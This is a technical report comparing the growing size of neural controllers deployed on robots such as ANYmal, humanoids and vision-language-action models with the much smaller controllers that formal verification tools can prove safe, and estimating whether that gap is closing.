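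ANYmal's walking controller runs at 200 control steps per second. Competition tools have verified at most 50 steps from a full initial set, which would be a quarter of a second for ANYmal. In one test, the robot followed commands for five minutes, or 60,000 steps, without a failure.

Developers have some choice over the control rate. Hwangbo and colleagues trained another policy to get the robot back on its feet after a fall, which takes less than three seconds. They trained it at 20 commands per second but ran it at 100 because the robot then made less noise, and they found no difference in performance. Getting up takes up to 60 control steps at the lower rate and up to 300 at the higher one. For some tasks, a developer who wants a proof could therefore use a lower rate, which leaves fewer steps to verify, without making the controller worse. Getting up would still be hard to verify because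 the collision model has 41 bodies that can touch the ground or each other.

Computing power did not limit the network's size. One evaluation takes 25 microseconds on a single processor thread, and commands are 5 milliseconds apart, so a network 200 times slower could still have produced each command on time.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) presented a walking policy that also perceives the terrain. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), Miki and colleagues added perception to a learned controller that walks without seeing the ground. The policy also learns how much to rely on terrain measurements, since they can be wrong. It ran on ANYmal-C, a later version of the robot, in a variety of natural environments.

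Compact controllers also run machines other than walking robots. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues used one on the TCV tokamak, a Swiss fusion experiment that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. It read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. The network has at most a tenth of a millisecond to compute each command, so its size is much more constrained than that of ANYmal's network. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each to race a drone against human champions.

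| Machine | Year | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, walking | 2019 | 384 | 59,532 | 97 | 12 | 200 |
| ANYmal-C, walking with terrain perception | 2022 | – | – | – | – | – |
| TCV tokamak | 2022 | – | – | 92 | 19 | 10,000 |
| Racing drone | 2023 | 256 | 21,124 | 31 | 4 | 100 |

These numbers show no growth. The drone's network is four years newer than ANYmal's but has a third fewer hidden neurons and little more than a third of the parameters. However, two networks for different machines can't establish a trend, and a drone that needs four commands may need a smaller network than a robot with 12 joints. Comparing controllers for one machine over several years would be a better test. ANYmal's controllers could well be growing, because perceiving the terrain requires additional inputs. Without confirmed sizes from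 2025 and 2026, we can't tell whether compact controllers have grown.

### Humanoid controllers

Humanoid robots allow a cleaner comparison because several research groups use the same machine, the Unitree G1. It is 1.3 metres tall and has 29 joints, so its body and joints have 70 state variables, including velocities. Many of its controllers also do the same task, motion tracking. The network receives a reference motion, usually recorded from a person, and has to make the robot reproduce it without falling.

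Some of these networks are simple. In *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025), a three-layer network sends 50 commands per second to a low-level controller that runs at 500 Hz. On the real robot, the researchers locked two waist joints to stabilize the hardware, which reduces the state variables to 66. The policies in *BeyondMimic* (2025) run on the G1's onboard processor in less than a millisecond per evaluation. Evaluation time can't substitute for a missing parameter count, because it also depends on the processor and the software.

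To test whether much larger networks would help, NVIDIA's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained motion trackers with 1.2, 16 and 42 million parameters on 100 million frames of recorded human movement. All experiments on the real G1 used the largest one, at 50 commands per second. It completed 123 of 124 test motions, with one attempt at each.

SONIC's inputs also make the closed loop harder to analyse. The part that commands the joints receives measurements from the current step and the nine before it. Each step contributes 93 numbers: the position, velocity and previous command of each joint, plus three numbers each for the body's rotation rate and the direction of gravity. Another 64 numbers encode the reference motion, for a total of 994 inputs. Since each command depends on earlier measurements, a proof would have to track them as well as the robot's current state. It would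 also have to fix the reference motion in advance or cover every motion the controller might receive.

The tracker in *Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer, trained in versions with 5.7, 22.1 and 80.4 million parameters. Only the two smaller versions have results on the real G1, so SONIC still holds the size record on hardware among these controllers. If simulation counted, the largest version would have almost doubled that record in seven months. Qi and colleagues also list an earlier transformer tracker for humanoid robots, from 2024.

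In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also trained transformers of several sizes and tested their approach on a real G1. The version they compared with other controllers in simulation has only 3 million parameters.

| G1 controller | Year | Parameters of largest version on hardware | Largest version in simulation | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
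| Adaptive motion tracking | 2025 | – (three-layer network) | – | 50 |
| BeyondMimic | 2025 | – | – | – |
| SONIC | 2025 | 42 million | 42 million | 50 |
| Humanoid-GPT | 2026 | 22.1 million | 80.4 million | – |
| Zeng and colleagues' transformer | 2026 | – | – | – |

Whether the record keeps rising depends partly on what developers gain from larger networks. In SONIC's simulated tests on unfamiliar motions, enlarging the network from 1.2 to 42 million parameters reduced the average position error by 14 percent, from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres, and the failure rate from 2.0 to 0.4 percent. The lower failure rate may justify a network 35 times as large, even if the robot's motions look much the same.

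Humanoid-GPT's results on the real robot are less clear. Qi and colleagues compared the two smaller versions on four dances absent from the training data. The 22.1-million-parameter version followed the joint positions 5 to 9 percent more closely on three of them, but 4 percent less closely on the fourth. In simulation, increasing the size from 22.1 to 80.4 million parameters raised the success rate from 90.4 to 92.6 percent.

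Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a good controller can be much smaller. On new motions, their 3-million-parameter network had an average position error of 4.0 centimetres relative to the robot's own body, compared with 4.3 for SONIC. If the SONIC model they downloaded is the 42-million-parameter version, their network is a fourteenth of its size. They also found that enlarging the transformer brought diminishing returns.

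The success rates in that comparison, 98 percent against 59, are a limited measure of quality because a motion counts as successful only if the robot stays close to the reference's absolute position, which SONIC is not designed to track. When Zeng and colleagues ran their own model in a mode that also ignores absolute position, its success rate fell to 26 percent.

SONIC's policy takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per step on the robot's onboard graphics processor, and 20 milliseconds are available, so computing time would allow a much larger network. Humanoid-GPT takes less than 1.5 milliseconds, though on a desktop graphics card. The record size for policies run on hardware could therefore rise again soon, but its growth so far comes from a single large increase in 2025.

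### Vision-language-action models

The third population starts with Google's RT-1, which had 35 million parameters in December 2022. Its successor, RT-2, had up to 55 billion by July 2023, about 1,600 times as many. RT-1 was a network designed for robots. RT-2 was larger mostly because Google started from a large model already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further to output robot actions.

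| Model | Date | Parameters | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | December 2022 | 35 million | 3 |
| RT-2, largest version | July 2023 | 55 billion | 1 to 3 |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 7 billion | about 6 |
| π0 | October 2024 | 3.3 billion | up to 50 |
| Helix | February 2025 | 7 billion, plus 80 million | 200 |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | 2.2 billion | 120 |
| Gemini Robotics | March 2025 | – | – |

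In these figures, the size of the largest deployed policy jumped once, with RT-2 in 2023. Later models with a confirmed size are all much smaller, at 2 to 7 billion parameters, and show no upward trend.

There are practical reasons to use smaller models. The largest RT-2 needed a remote server and produced only one to three commands per second, while a smaller model can run on a single graphics card near or inside the robot. OpenVLA also reported better results than a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 on a set of manipulation tasks. As with humanoid controllers, better training data and design could partly replace size.

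The levelling off is established only up to March 2025. The series has no confirmed sizes for Gemini Robotics or the 2026 models, and one very large model among them would mean that growth had resumed.

The command rate of these models can also be misleading. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs a batch of future commands each time it runs. On a robot that executes 50 commands per second, it receives new camera images only about twice a second, and the robot carries out the commands in between without further feedback. A proof depends on how often the network receives new measurements, so for this robot it would deal with about two steps per second, each with 25 commands to analyse.

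### Which network the size belongs to

Many large models do not command the joints directly. Helix, built by the robot maker Figure, consists of a 7-billion-parameter network that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times per second and an 80-million-parameter network that commands the robot 200 times per second. Either parameter count could be cited as the size of Helix, though the first is almost 90 times the second.

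Luo and colleagues similarly connected SONIC to GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model with about 3 billion parameters. GR00T outputs 78 numbers, of which 64 describe the next movement and 14 set the hand joints. SONIC turns the 64 numbers into target positions for the body's joints. A simple formula then computes each joint's motor torque from the difference between its target and actual positions.

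Even SONIC's 42 million parameters may not all be active in a control step. It has three encoders for different kinds of reference motion, and only one runs at a time. When GR00T supplies the 64 numbers directly, no encoder has to run. Another part of the network reconstructs the reference motion during training and is not needed to command the joints. The 42 million is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of parameters a verifier would have to analyse at each step.

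The small, fast network produces the commands, but the large one can still determine whether the robot succeeds, so there is reason to count both. Luo and colleagues had GR00T specify movements either as SONIC's 64 numbers or as explicit body poses. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 68 percent of attempts with the numbers and 27 percent with the poses. The poses led to jerky movements and poor control of direction, which the fast controller did not correct.

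A closed-loop analysis can leave out a large network if the network receives no new measurements while the robot is moving. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use planners with millions of parameters to generate paths before the robot sets off. A tracking controller with at most 100 neurons then keeps the robot on a path. Because each path is a fixed list of positions, the small controller is the only network in the closed-loop analysis. They tested the method on a real two-wheeled robot.

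GR00T, by contrast, receives new camera images while the robot walks and grasps, and its next output depends on what has happened so far. It is therefore part of the closed loop, even though it never commands a body joint directly. A proof about the smaller controller might still protect the robot, but it would not verify the whole system.

### The largest, the typical and the safety-relevant policy

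The largest policies are the easiest to follow over time, because developers usually announce when they have made a network larger. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to what most robots use. Luo and colleagues write that leading humanoid controllers are often three-layer networks trained on a few graphics processors for a single task. The G1 could therefore be listed in 2025 with a three-layer network, a 42-million-parameter tracker or a model with about 3 billion parameters, and choosing a different kind of policy each year could produce almost any trend.

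Published papers are not a random sample of robots. A paper about scaling has to give parameter counts, while a paper about a new skill may describe its network in half a sentence, so the median of the known sizes would probably be too high. It would also give a brief laboratory demonstration the same weight as a controller in daily use. Hwangbo and colleagues tested their policies on the real ANYmal for more than three months, whereas SONIC performed each of its 124 test motions once. The size of a typical policy could mean the median across papers, robots or hours of operation, and there is no reason to expect these medians to be equal.

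Anyone who needs a guarantee needs it for the policy whose failure could cause harm. Manganaris and colleagues point out that robots in homes and hospitals need policies we can be more confident in, but the growing complexity that makes these robots possible also makes that confidence harder to achieve. The size of the network to be verified depends on the property. A simple limiter with no neural network may be enough to keep a motor within its torque limit. A proof that the robot won't fall on someone has to cover the controller that keeps it balanced, which in SONIC has up to 42 million parameters. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation and warn that the robot may lose balance during very dynamic motions.

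A robot can also keep its balance while carrying a hot pan towards a child. A proof that rules this out would have to cover either the model that interprets the camera images and chooses the movement, or a separate safeguard that can stop the robot. A year-by-year list of safety-relevant policies would therefore need to state the property alongside each size, because the same robot could appear with no neurons or with billions of parameters.

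## Guarantees for systems that contain a large policy

A robot that runs a large policy can have a proven guarantee even if no tool can analyse that policy. Nath and colleagues consider it intractable to verify planners with millions of neurons directly, since verification tools handle only a few hundred. Engineers can instead put a small verified controller between the large network and the motors, train or build the controller to be easy to verify, or accept something weaker than a proof. Someone could call the result of any of these a verified robot, so the verified series needs a rule for which size, if any, to record for each.

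### A small controller beneath a large planner

Nath and colleagues first train a tracking controller. At each step, it receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on a planned path, and outputs a command that should reduce them. Training penalises distance from the path and any violation of the limits on states and commands. In most of the experiments, the network has two hidden layers of eight neurons. The controller can follow any path it receives, so a new plan requires no retraining.

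The verifier then takes one path from the planner and holds it fixed. It links 100 copies of the tracking controller and the plant equations into one graph and computes linear bounds on the state at every step. These bounds hold for every starting state in the initial set and every sequence of disturbances within known limits. The path passes if the bounded region at every step avoids all obstacles and the final region lies inside the goal.

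A generative planner can offer several routes, such as one above an obstacle and one below it, but with a single path the robot would do the same thing every time. Nath and colleagues therefore sample many paths, discard those that fail the check and store the rest in a library. Before the robot moves, the planner generates a new path, and a program finds the most similar one in the library. The robot follows that stored path, and the new path is used only to select it.

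A larger library imitates the planner more closely. Suppose each sampled path has a probability p of being close enough to the one the planner will later generate. After C samples, the chance that the library contains such a path is

1 − (1 − p)^C ≥ 1 − e^(−pC).

With p = 0.1, 30 samples give a probability of at least 95 percent. This probability only describes how well the robot imitates the planner, and the result assumes a plant without disturbances. The safety proof for each stored path doesn't depend on that probability.

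The table lists three of the proofs, each for a 16-neuron controller and 100 control steps. All other coordinates start at fixed values.

| Plant | State dimension | Range of each starting position | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | ±1.5 | 101 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | ±0.15 | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | ±0.1 | 2,153 s |

The last row matters for the verified frontier because none of the tools in the CLIPPER comparison could verify the competition's 12-state quadrotor in discrete time. But the controller in that row has a twelfth as many neurons as the competition's, and its starting states vary in three coordinates instead of six.

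In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images and text, planned paths around obstacles. When the tracking controller followed these paths without any check, only 8 of 50 runs were safe. With the library, the verifier certified every start in the initial set. Both versions used the same tracking controller, so most of the improvement must come from rejecting bad paths. A real two-wheeled robot also followed paths planned by Gemini and stayed within the computed sets.

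The method requires a small controller. Larger controllers followed the path more closely, which shrank the true reachable set, but the computed set grew because the bounds became looser. For a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

The proof assumes that the robot's state is known, that disturbances stay within their limits and that the obstacles are where they are in the model. If an obstacle moves before the robot starts, checking its new position against the stored sets takes about 0.12 seconds. A path that changes during the motion is a bigger problem. Two verified paths could be joined if the last computed set of the first lay inside the initial set of the second, but a policy such as GR00T never fixes a path that a verifier could check in advance.

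### Training a controller to be easy to verify

The competition's two navigation controllers have 4,610 parameters each, but the one trained for robustness is much easier to verify. The robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle and must be near the origin after six seconds, or 30 control steps. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts the weights using individual states, whereas the training algorithm for the robust network used a whole set of possible states at each update. Sasaki and colleagues report these times for 2026:

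| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no proof | 33 s |

Training can make such a difference because controllers that compute the same function can have different interval bounds. For example, the two-neuron controller from the first section computes u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Add two more neurons that contribute 5 ReLU(x) and −5 ReLU(x). They cancel, so the controller still computes u = −x, but interval arithmetic bounds them separately and widens the computed command range for x in [−1, 1] from [−1, 1] to [−6, 6]. Standard training does not penalise this widening, because it only evaluates the output at individual points. Set-based training computes bounds on the output and can penalise their width.

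*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares set-based training with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the controller perform badly and trains on them. Adversarial training improved the controller only against the attack used in training, while set-based training produced networks that a verifier could prove robust.

Set-based training sped up CORA by a factor of 181 and CROWN-Reach by a factor of 6, so the benefit depends heavily on the tool. The competition also has only one network of each kind, and another pair might give quite different factors.

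This approach doesn't change the size of the controller, so a chart of parameters over time would not show its effect. It could also raise the record without any improvement in the verification tools, for instance if someone retrained the docking controller this way and CORA then verified it. The approach doesn't help an engineer who has to verify an existing policy and cannot retrain it. The competition's networks are small, so its results don't show whether the benefit carries over to networks with millions of parameters.

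### Controllers made of lookup tables

A more radical option is to replace the neurons. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train controllers that compile into Boolean circuits, which compute only with zeros and ones. The circuit compares each measurement with a series of thresholds and records the results as bits. Small lookup tables combine these bits, and the output is one of a finite number of commands. On five simulated tasks, including a humanoid, the circuits performed about as well as ordinary networks. These results do not include safety proofs.

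The thresholds divide the state space into box-shaped cells, and the controller outputs the same command throughout each cell, so the verifier can use that exact command. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the command in the cell [0.8, 1] is −0.9. The next state is then 1.1x − 0.45, which lies between 0.43 and 0.65. For the neural controller, intervals gave an upper bound of 0.7 on the same piece because they also had to cover a range of commands. The bounds on the plant can still be loose, and the verifier has to split any computed set that crosses into several cells.

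The cells also make it possible to repair a controller that fails verification. Blocking the last unsafe command is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. The method in Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, works backwards from the failure:

1. The verifier computes reachable sets until one of them may enter an unsafe state at the next step.
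2. The program searches for another command that keeps the plant safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
3. A solver chooses one command per cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, and prefers commands close to the original ones.
4. The verifier starts again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always terminates and returns either a certified controller or "unknown". If the reachable sets stop growing, the certificate holds for all future time. The procedure finds a repair if one exists among the commands it searches, the plant bounds are tight enough to confirm it, and the solver doesn't run out of time.

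Kresse and colleagues trained three circuit controllers for the competition's unsolved docking benchmark and certified all three until the spacecraft docked, from an initial region that contains the competition's. Certification took 15 to 65 minutes per controller and covered more than 850 control steps. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in 24 percent of simulated runs before its repair, which changed 3,309 of more than 330 million cells. The competition's network earned a similar reward and was safe in all simulated runs from the same region, so the form of the controller seems to have been the main obstacle to a proof.

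On a modified version of the navigation task, the original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated robot almost never visited some of these cells, so the changes may have removed rare failures or just compensated for loose bounds. For a cruise controller with two state variables, repair and verification took 19 seconds, and the certificate has no time limit.

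All three plants have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge. ANYmal's walking policy has 97 inputs, and even one threshold per input would create 2⁹⁷ cells, or about 10²⁹. A verifier would have to check only the cells the robot can reach, but a reachable set with some width in many dimensions still crosses a great many cells. The proofs also depend on bounds on the plant's motion between control steps. The researchers derived these bounds separately for each benchmark, initially using generative AI and then reviewing the results. An error in the bounds could invalidate the certificates, so they would be worth checking independently.

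### Safe as long as the errors stay within a bound

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a method for verifying controllers that rely on imperfect state estimates. For every starting state x, the method computes V(x), the smallest safety margin the plant will have before the horizon ends if all errors and disturbances are as bad as their limits allow. A starting state is safe if V(x) is positive. The solver works backwards from the end of the horizon on a grid of states. With three state variables and 101 points per axis, the grid has about a million points and the calculation takes at most two seconds, but with 12 state variables the grid would have more than 10²⁴ points.

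Learned Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids the grid by training a neural network to approximate V. The proof then holds only if the network's error is also bounded, because the network may assign a positive margin to an unsafe state. Bounding the error at every state is another verification problem, and checking it on samples gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Lin and colleagues leave learned methods to future work, so their results don't have this weakness.

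Lin and colleagues' guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the network's errors stay within chosen limits. In one example, a vision network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose limits that contained a given share of them. With limits that contained 99.68 percent of the errors, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that contained 99.7 percent, the controller no longer passes verification.

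The 99.68 percent figure is the chance that the error on a single image stays within the limits, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera delivered ten images per second and the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 errors in a run stayed within the limits would be 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 53 percent. The chance of a safe run would be higher, because a single large error rarely pushes an aircraft off the runway. But large errors may be more common on a real runway than in the simulator.

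The proof uses only a bound on the vision network's errors, so that network's size does not belong in the verified series. In another experiment, the controller itself was a network with 256 hidden neurons and 17,153 parameters. The verifier bounded its commands throughout the grid, so this network can be included in the series, with a plant of three state variables. However, the grid solution is a numerical approximation, and a strict proof would also need a bound on its error.

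The comparison with NNV suggests the method is worth developing where it is feasible. For the same 256-neuron controller, NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as this method's. The ratio grew with the horizon because NNV's errors accumulated from step to step.

### What a probability covers

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish formal verification from validation methods with weaker guarantees, such as searching for counterexamples. If N independent test runs all succeed, the failure probability is at most about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. A thousand successful runs give a bound of 0.3 percent, and a bound of one in a million requires three million runs. The bound applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover a particular starting state or an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance.

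This approach can miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated a quadcopter a million times and found seven collisions. At that rate, a fleet making a thousand such flights a day would have a collision about every five months. Yet with only 100,000 runs, they would have had about an even chance of finding none. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so the verifier would have rejected this path without any simulation.

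Random tests can also miss the combinations of errors that lead to unsafe behavior. For one controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories with random estimation errors from each point on their grid, and still classified many unsafe starting states as safe. Independent random errors rarely all push the robot in the same direction, as they do in the worst case.

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a bound for the next one. Suppose an engineer records how far a robot strays from its path in each of 99 runs and sorts the results. If the next run is another draw from the same source, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of staying below the 95th smallest recorded value. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. As Nath and colleagues point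 out, data from feedback control often violate this condition, since each command affects what the robot measures next. An adaptive version relaxes this requirement, but it guarantees that the bound holds at the intended rate only on average over a long time.

These methods work with a policy of any size because they don't depend on its internals. The same 99 runs would be enough for a three-layer network or for RT-2, which has 55 billion parameters. If such results counted as verification, a few days of testing would reduce the gap ratio to 1.

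### What a proof about the small part leaves open

The size of the verified network arguably matters little. People near a robot care whether it can hit them, and a proof about the controller closest to the motors can rule that out whatever the large network outputs. The proof still holds if the planner changes. Nath and colleagues trained a tracking controller on paths from one kind of planner, and the same controller later followed paths from Gemini.

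A safeguard that can override the policy would extend this argument to robots that react to new images. Kresse and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Maderbacher and colleagues in which a high-performance controller may act only in states from which a simpler controller is certified to recover. But the safeguard needs its own proof. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function that overrode apparently unsafe commands. Only 46.4 percent of 1,000 runs remained safe, because training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states.

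However, a proof covers only the failures that someone wrote into the specification. In one test, Nath and colleagues asked Gemini for a path that crossed a burger and avoided all other food. If the list of obstacles had left out one of the other items, a path across that item would have passed the check. On many robots, the list comes from a large vision network, so the proof depends on a network that nobody has verified. Even if the path is safe, it may lead the robot to the wrong place.

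The first argument is correct about collisions, and such a proof is worth having, but it doesn't justify adding the large network to the verified series. Replacing a planner of 3 million parameters with one of 3 billion would increase the supposed record a thousandfold without changing the verifier's calculation.

### Counting rules

The verified series should include only what the verifier analysed, so no result in this section exceeds the records of 500 neurons and 20,801 parameters. However, the longest horizon proved by reachability analysis rises from 50 control steps to 100 for a neural controller in discrete time, and to more than 850 for a circuit.

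| Approach | Size that enters the verified series | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller beneath a planner | The small controller, its plant and its horizon | The planner's size, and whether the path is fixed before the motion |
| Training for verifiability | The whole controller | The training method, since the result does not measure progress in tools alone |
| Boolean circuits | State dimension and horizon, but no neuron count | The number of lookup tables and of repaired cells |
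| Bounded estimation errors | The controller whose commands the verifier bounded, without the vision network | The error limits, how the researchers chose them and any unbounded numerical error |
| Learned Hamilton–Jacobi values, conformal prediction and sampling | Nothing, unless a sound check covers every state | In a separate list: the probability, the confidence level and the source of the test runs |

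## Computing the two growth rates and judging the trend

If a series has size S_a in year a and size S_b in year b, its growth factor is

g = (S_b / S_a)^(1/(b − a)).

A record that rises from 100 to 800 neurons in three years has g = 8^(1/3) = 2, even if the whole increase came in the last month. A value of 1 means no growth.

After t years, a gap ratio of G becomes G · (g_deployed / g_verified)^t. Setting this expression equal to 1 and solving for t gives the time to closure:

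t = ln G / (ln g_verified − ln g_deployed).

Suppose deployed policies are 10,000 times as large as the verified frontier and stay that size, while the verified frontier doubles every year. The gap then closes in 9.21 / 0.693 = 13.3 years. If deployed policies grew by half each year, closing the gap would take 32 years, and if they doubled each year, the gap would never close. An error in the initial gap, G, matters much less than an error in the growth factors. If deployed policies stay the same size, doubling the initial gap to 20,000 adds only one year.

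The racing drone's network has 21,124 parameters and the largest verified network has 20,801, a gap ratio of 1.02. But the verified network controls TORA, a cart with four state variables, so closing the gap in parameter count doesn't mean that anyone can verify the deployed drone system.

### Growth since 2022

*ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) dates several of the competition's records more precisely. In 2022 three tools verified the 500-neuron unicycle controller and the TORA controller with three layers of 100 neurons. CORA and POLAR verified the quadrotor, with 12 state variables and 50 control steps, from its full initial set. The records for neurons, parameters, state dimension and control steps were therefore the same in 2022 as in 2026, so each has a growth factor of 1.

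Papers outside the competition change only the control-step record. Nath and colleagues proved 100 steps for a neural controller in 2025, which gives g = 2^(1/3) = 1.26 from 2022 to 2025. The 850-step proof from 2026 does not count here because it is for a Boolean circuit.

A deployed policy has no fixed number of control steps, so the table assumes a five-minute run, the length of one of ANYmal's tests. The growth factor follows each pair of values.

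| Measure | Deployed policies | Verified record | Deployed size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Compact | 500 in 2022 and 2026 (1.00) | 384 in 2019, 256 in 2023 (0.90) | Cannot be told |
| Neurons | Humanoid | Same | No confirmed counts | Cannot be told |
| Neurons | Vision-language-action | Same | No confirmed counts | Cannot be told |
| Parameters | Compact | 20,801 in 2022 and 2026 (1.00) | 59,532 in 2019, 21,124 in 2023 (0.77) | Cannot be told |
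| Parameters | Humanoid | Same | Record of 42 million in 2025 and 2026 (1.0) | Stable for one year |
| Parameters | Vision-language-action | Same | 35 million in December 2022, record of 55 billion in March 2025 (26) | Widening, but stable since July 2023 |
| State dimension | Compact | 12 in 2022 and 2026 (1.00) | 36 in 2019 | Cannot be told |
| State dimension | Humanoid | Same | 70 in 2025 and 2026 (1.0) | Stable for one year |
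| State dimension | Vision-language-action | Same | No agreed count | Cannot be told |
| Control steps | Compact | 50 in 2022, 100 in 2025 (1.26) | 60,000 in 2019, 30,000 in 2023 (0.84) | Narrowing |
| Control steps | Humanoid | 100 in 2025 and 2026 (1.0) | 15,000 in 2025 | Cannot be told |
| Control steps | Vision-language-action | 50 in 2022, 100 in 2025 (1.26) | 900 in 2022, 36,000 in 2025 if every command counts (5.2) | Cannot be told |

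The growth factors for compact controllers compare a walking robot with a drone, so they don't establish a trend. Since the verified records are flat, even slow growth on the deployed side would widen the gap.

The gap in control steps would stop narrowing only if the command rate or the length of a run rose by 26 percent a year, and nothing in the data suggests this. For ANYmal's five-minute run, the gap ratio fell from 1,200 to 600. At that pace the gap would take another 28 years to close, although a certificate without a time limit could close it at once. The 100-step proof is for a controller with only 16 neurons, so it does little to bring a proof for ANYmal's network closer.

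The largest humanoid controller has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest verified one. Even if humanoid controllers grew no larger, the size of the largest verified controller would have to increase by a factor of 2.1 every year to catch up in ten years, and it has not increased in the past four years.

Vision-language-action models have the highest growth factor, but all of that growth happened between December 2022 and July 2023, when RT-2 appeared. With RT-2 as the record, the gap ratio is about 2.6 million. These models have no agreed state dimension because the plant also includes the objects the robot handles, such as cups and drawers. Their control steps are also ambiguous because a model such as π0 sends many commands for each new image.

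### How much the verdicts depend on the data points

Most of the verdicts change under a different but defensible choice. Each arrow in the table points from the growth factor used above to the alternative.

| Change | Growth factor | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest verified loop on neurons, parameters or state dimension | 1.00 → 1.00 | None |
| Verified state dimension in discrete time only | 1.00 → 1.26 | Stable becomes narrowing for humanoids |
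| Verified control steps from the competition only | 1.26 → 1.00 | Narrowing becomes "cannot be told" |
| Verified control steps including CartPole's reduced initial set | 1.26 → 3.2 | Narrows faster |
| Vision-language-action models without RT-2 | 26 → 12 | Still widening |
| Largest new vision-language-action model, starting with RT-2 | 26 → 0.27 | Widening becomes narrowing |
| Median vision-language-action model, 2024 to 2025 | 26 → 0.9 | Widening becomes narrowing |
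| Largest new humanoid controller instead of the record | 1.0 → 0.33 | Stable becomes narrowing |
| Humanoid controllers that ran only in simulation included | 1.0 → 3.0 | Stable becomes widening |

The last two rows both compare SONIC with Humanoid-GPT. The two are only seven months apart, so converting either change into a yearly rate exaggerates it.

Which robots are counted matters just as much. If all legged robots are put in a single series, from ANYmal's 59,532 parameters in 2019 to SONIC's 42 million in 2025, then deployed policies tripled in size every year and the gap widened enormously. But a modern ANYmal controller might still be small, and then the growth would come entirely from adding humanoids to the series.

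Comparing against a typical humanoid controller instead of the largest one would probably shrink the gap by a large factor, since many humanoid controllers are three-layer networks. It would not show whether the gap is closing, because the sizes of typical controllers in successive years are unconfirmed.

The first row of the table covers verified controllers. Without the unicycle, the neuron record is TORA's 300. Without TORA, the parameter record is the quadrotor's 9,347, and without the quadrotor, the largest plants have six state variables. Tools verified all of these loops in both 2022 and 2026, so the records stay the same whichever of the three benchmarks is removed. This is weak evidence that the tools stagnated, because the benchmarks left so little room for growth.

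A tool that solved every open benchmark in 2026 would still have left the growth factor since 2022 at 1.006 for neurons and 1 for state dimension. Solving docking could have raised the factor to 1.34 for parameters, and solving CartPole could have raised it to 1.78 for control steps, so the lack of growth on those two measures does reflect the tools' failure to solve those benchmarks. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the competition's limit on network size already applied in 2021.

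Even the failure on docking may be partly due to how long the developers were willing to wait. In 2022 POLAR analysed four small pieces at corners of the initial set, in about 57 seconds each, and found no safety violation. Covering the whole set would require 15,876 pieces of that size. If each one were provable and took as long, the complete proof would take about ten and a half days on one machine, and much less on several. In 2022 it would have set a record of 67,586 parameters. This is an estimate, and nobody has reported such a run.

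If someone proves docking in 2027, the parameter record will have grown by a factor of 3.2 per year measured from 2026, but 1.27 per year measured from 2022. A headline saying that verification "tripled in a year" would be correct but badly misleading.

Separating the kinds of guarantee also changes the result. In discrete time, the older tool OVERTVerify can verify the cruise controller, whose plant has six state variables. If the tool's 2022 version could also do this, Nath and colleagues' 12-state quadcopter doubled the discrete-time record in three years, although its controller has only 16 neurons, compared with 100 in the cruise controller. For certificates, the record number of state variables dates from 2021 if Dai and colleagues' learned quadrotor model counts. If it doesn't, the record is now ten, set by Harapanahalli and colleagues.

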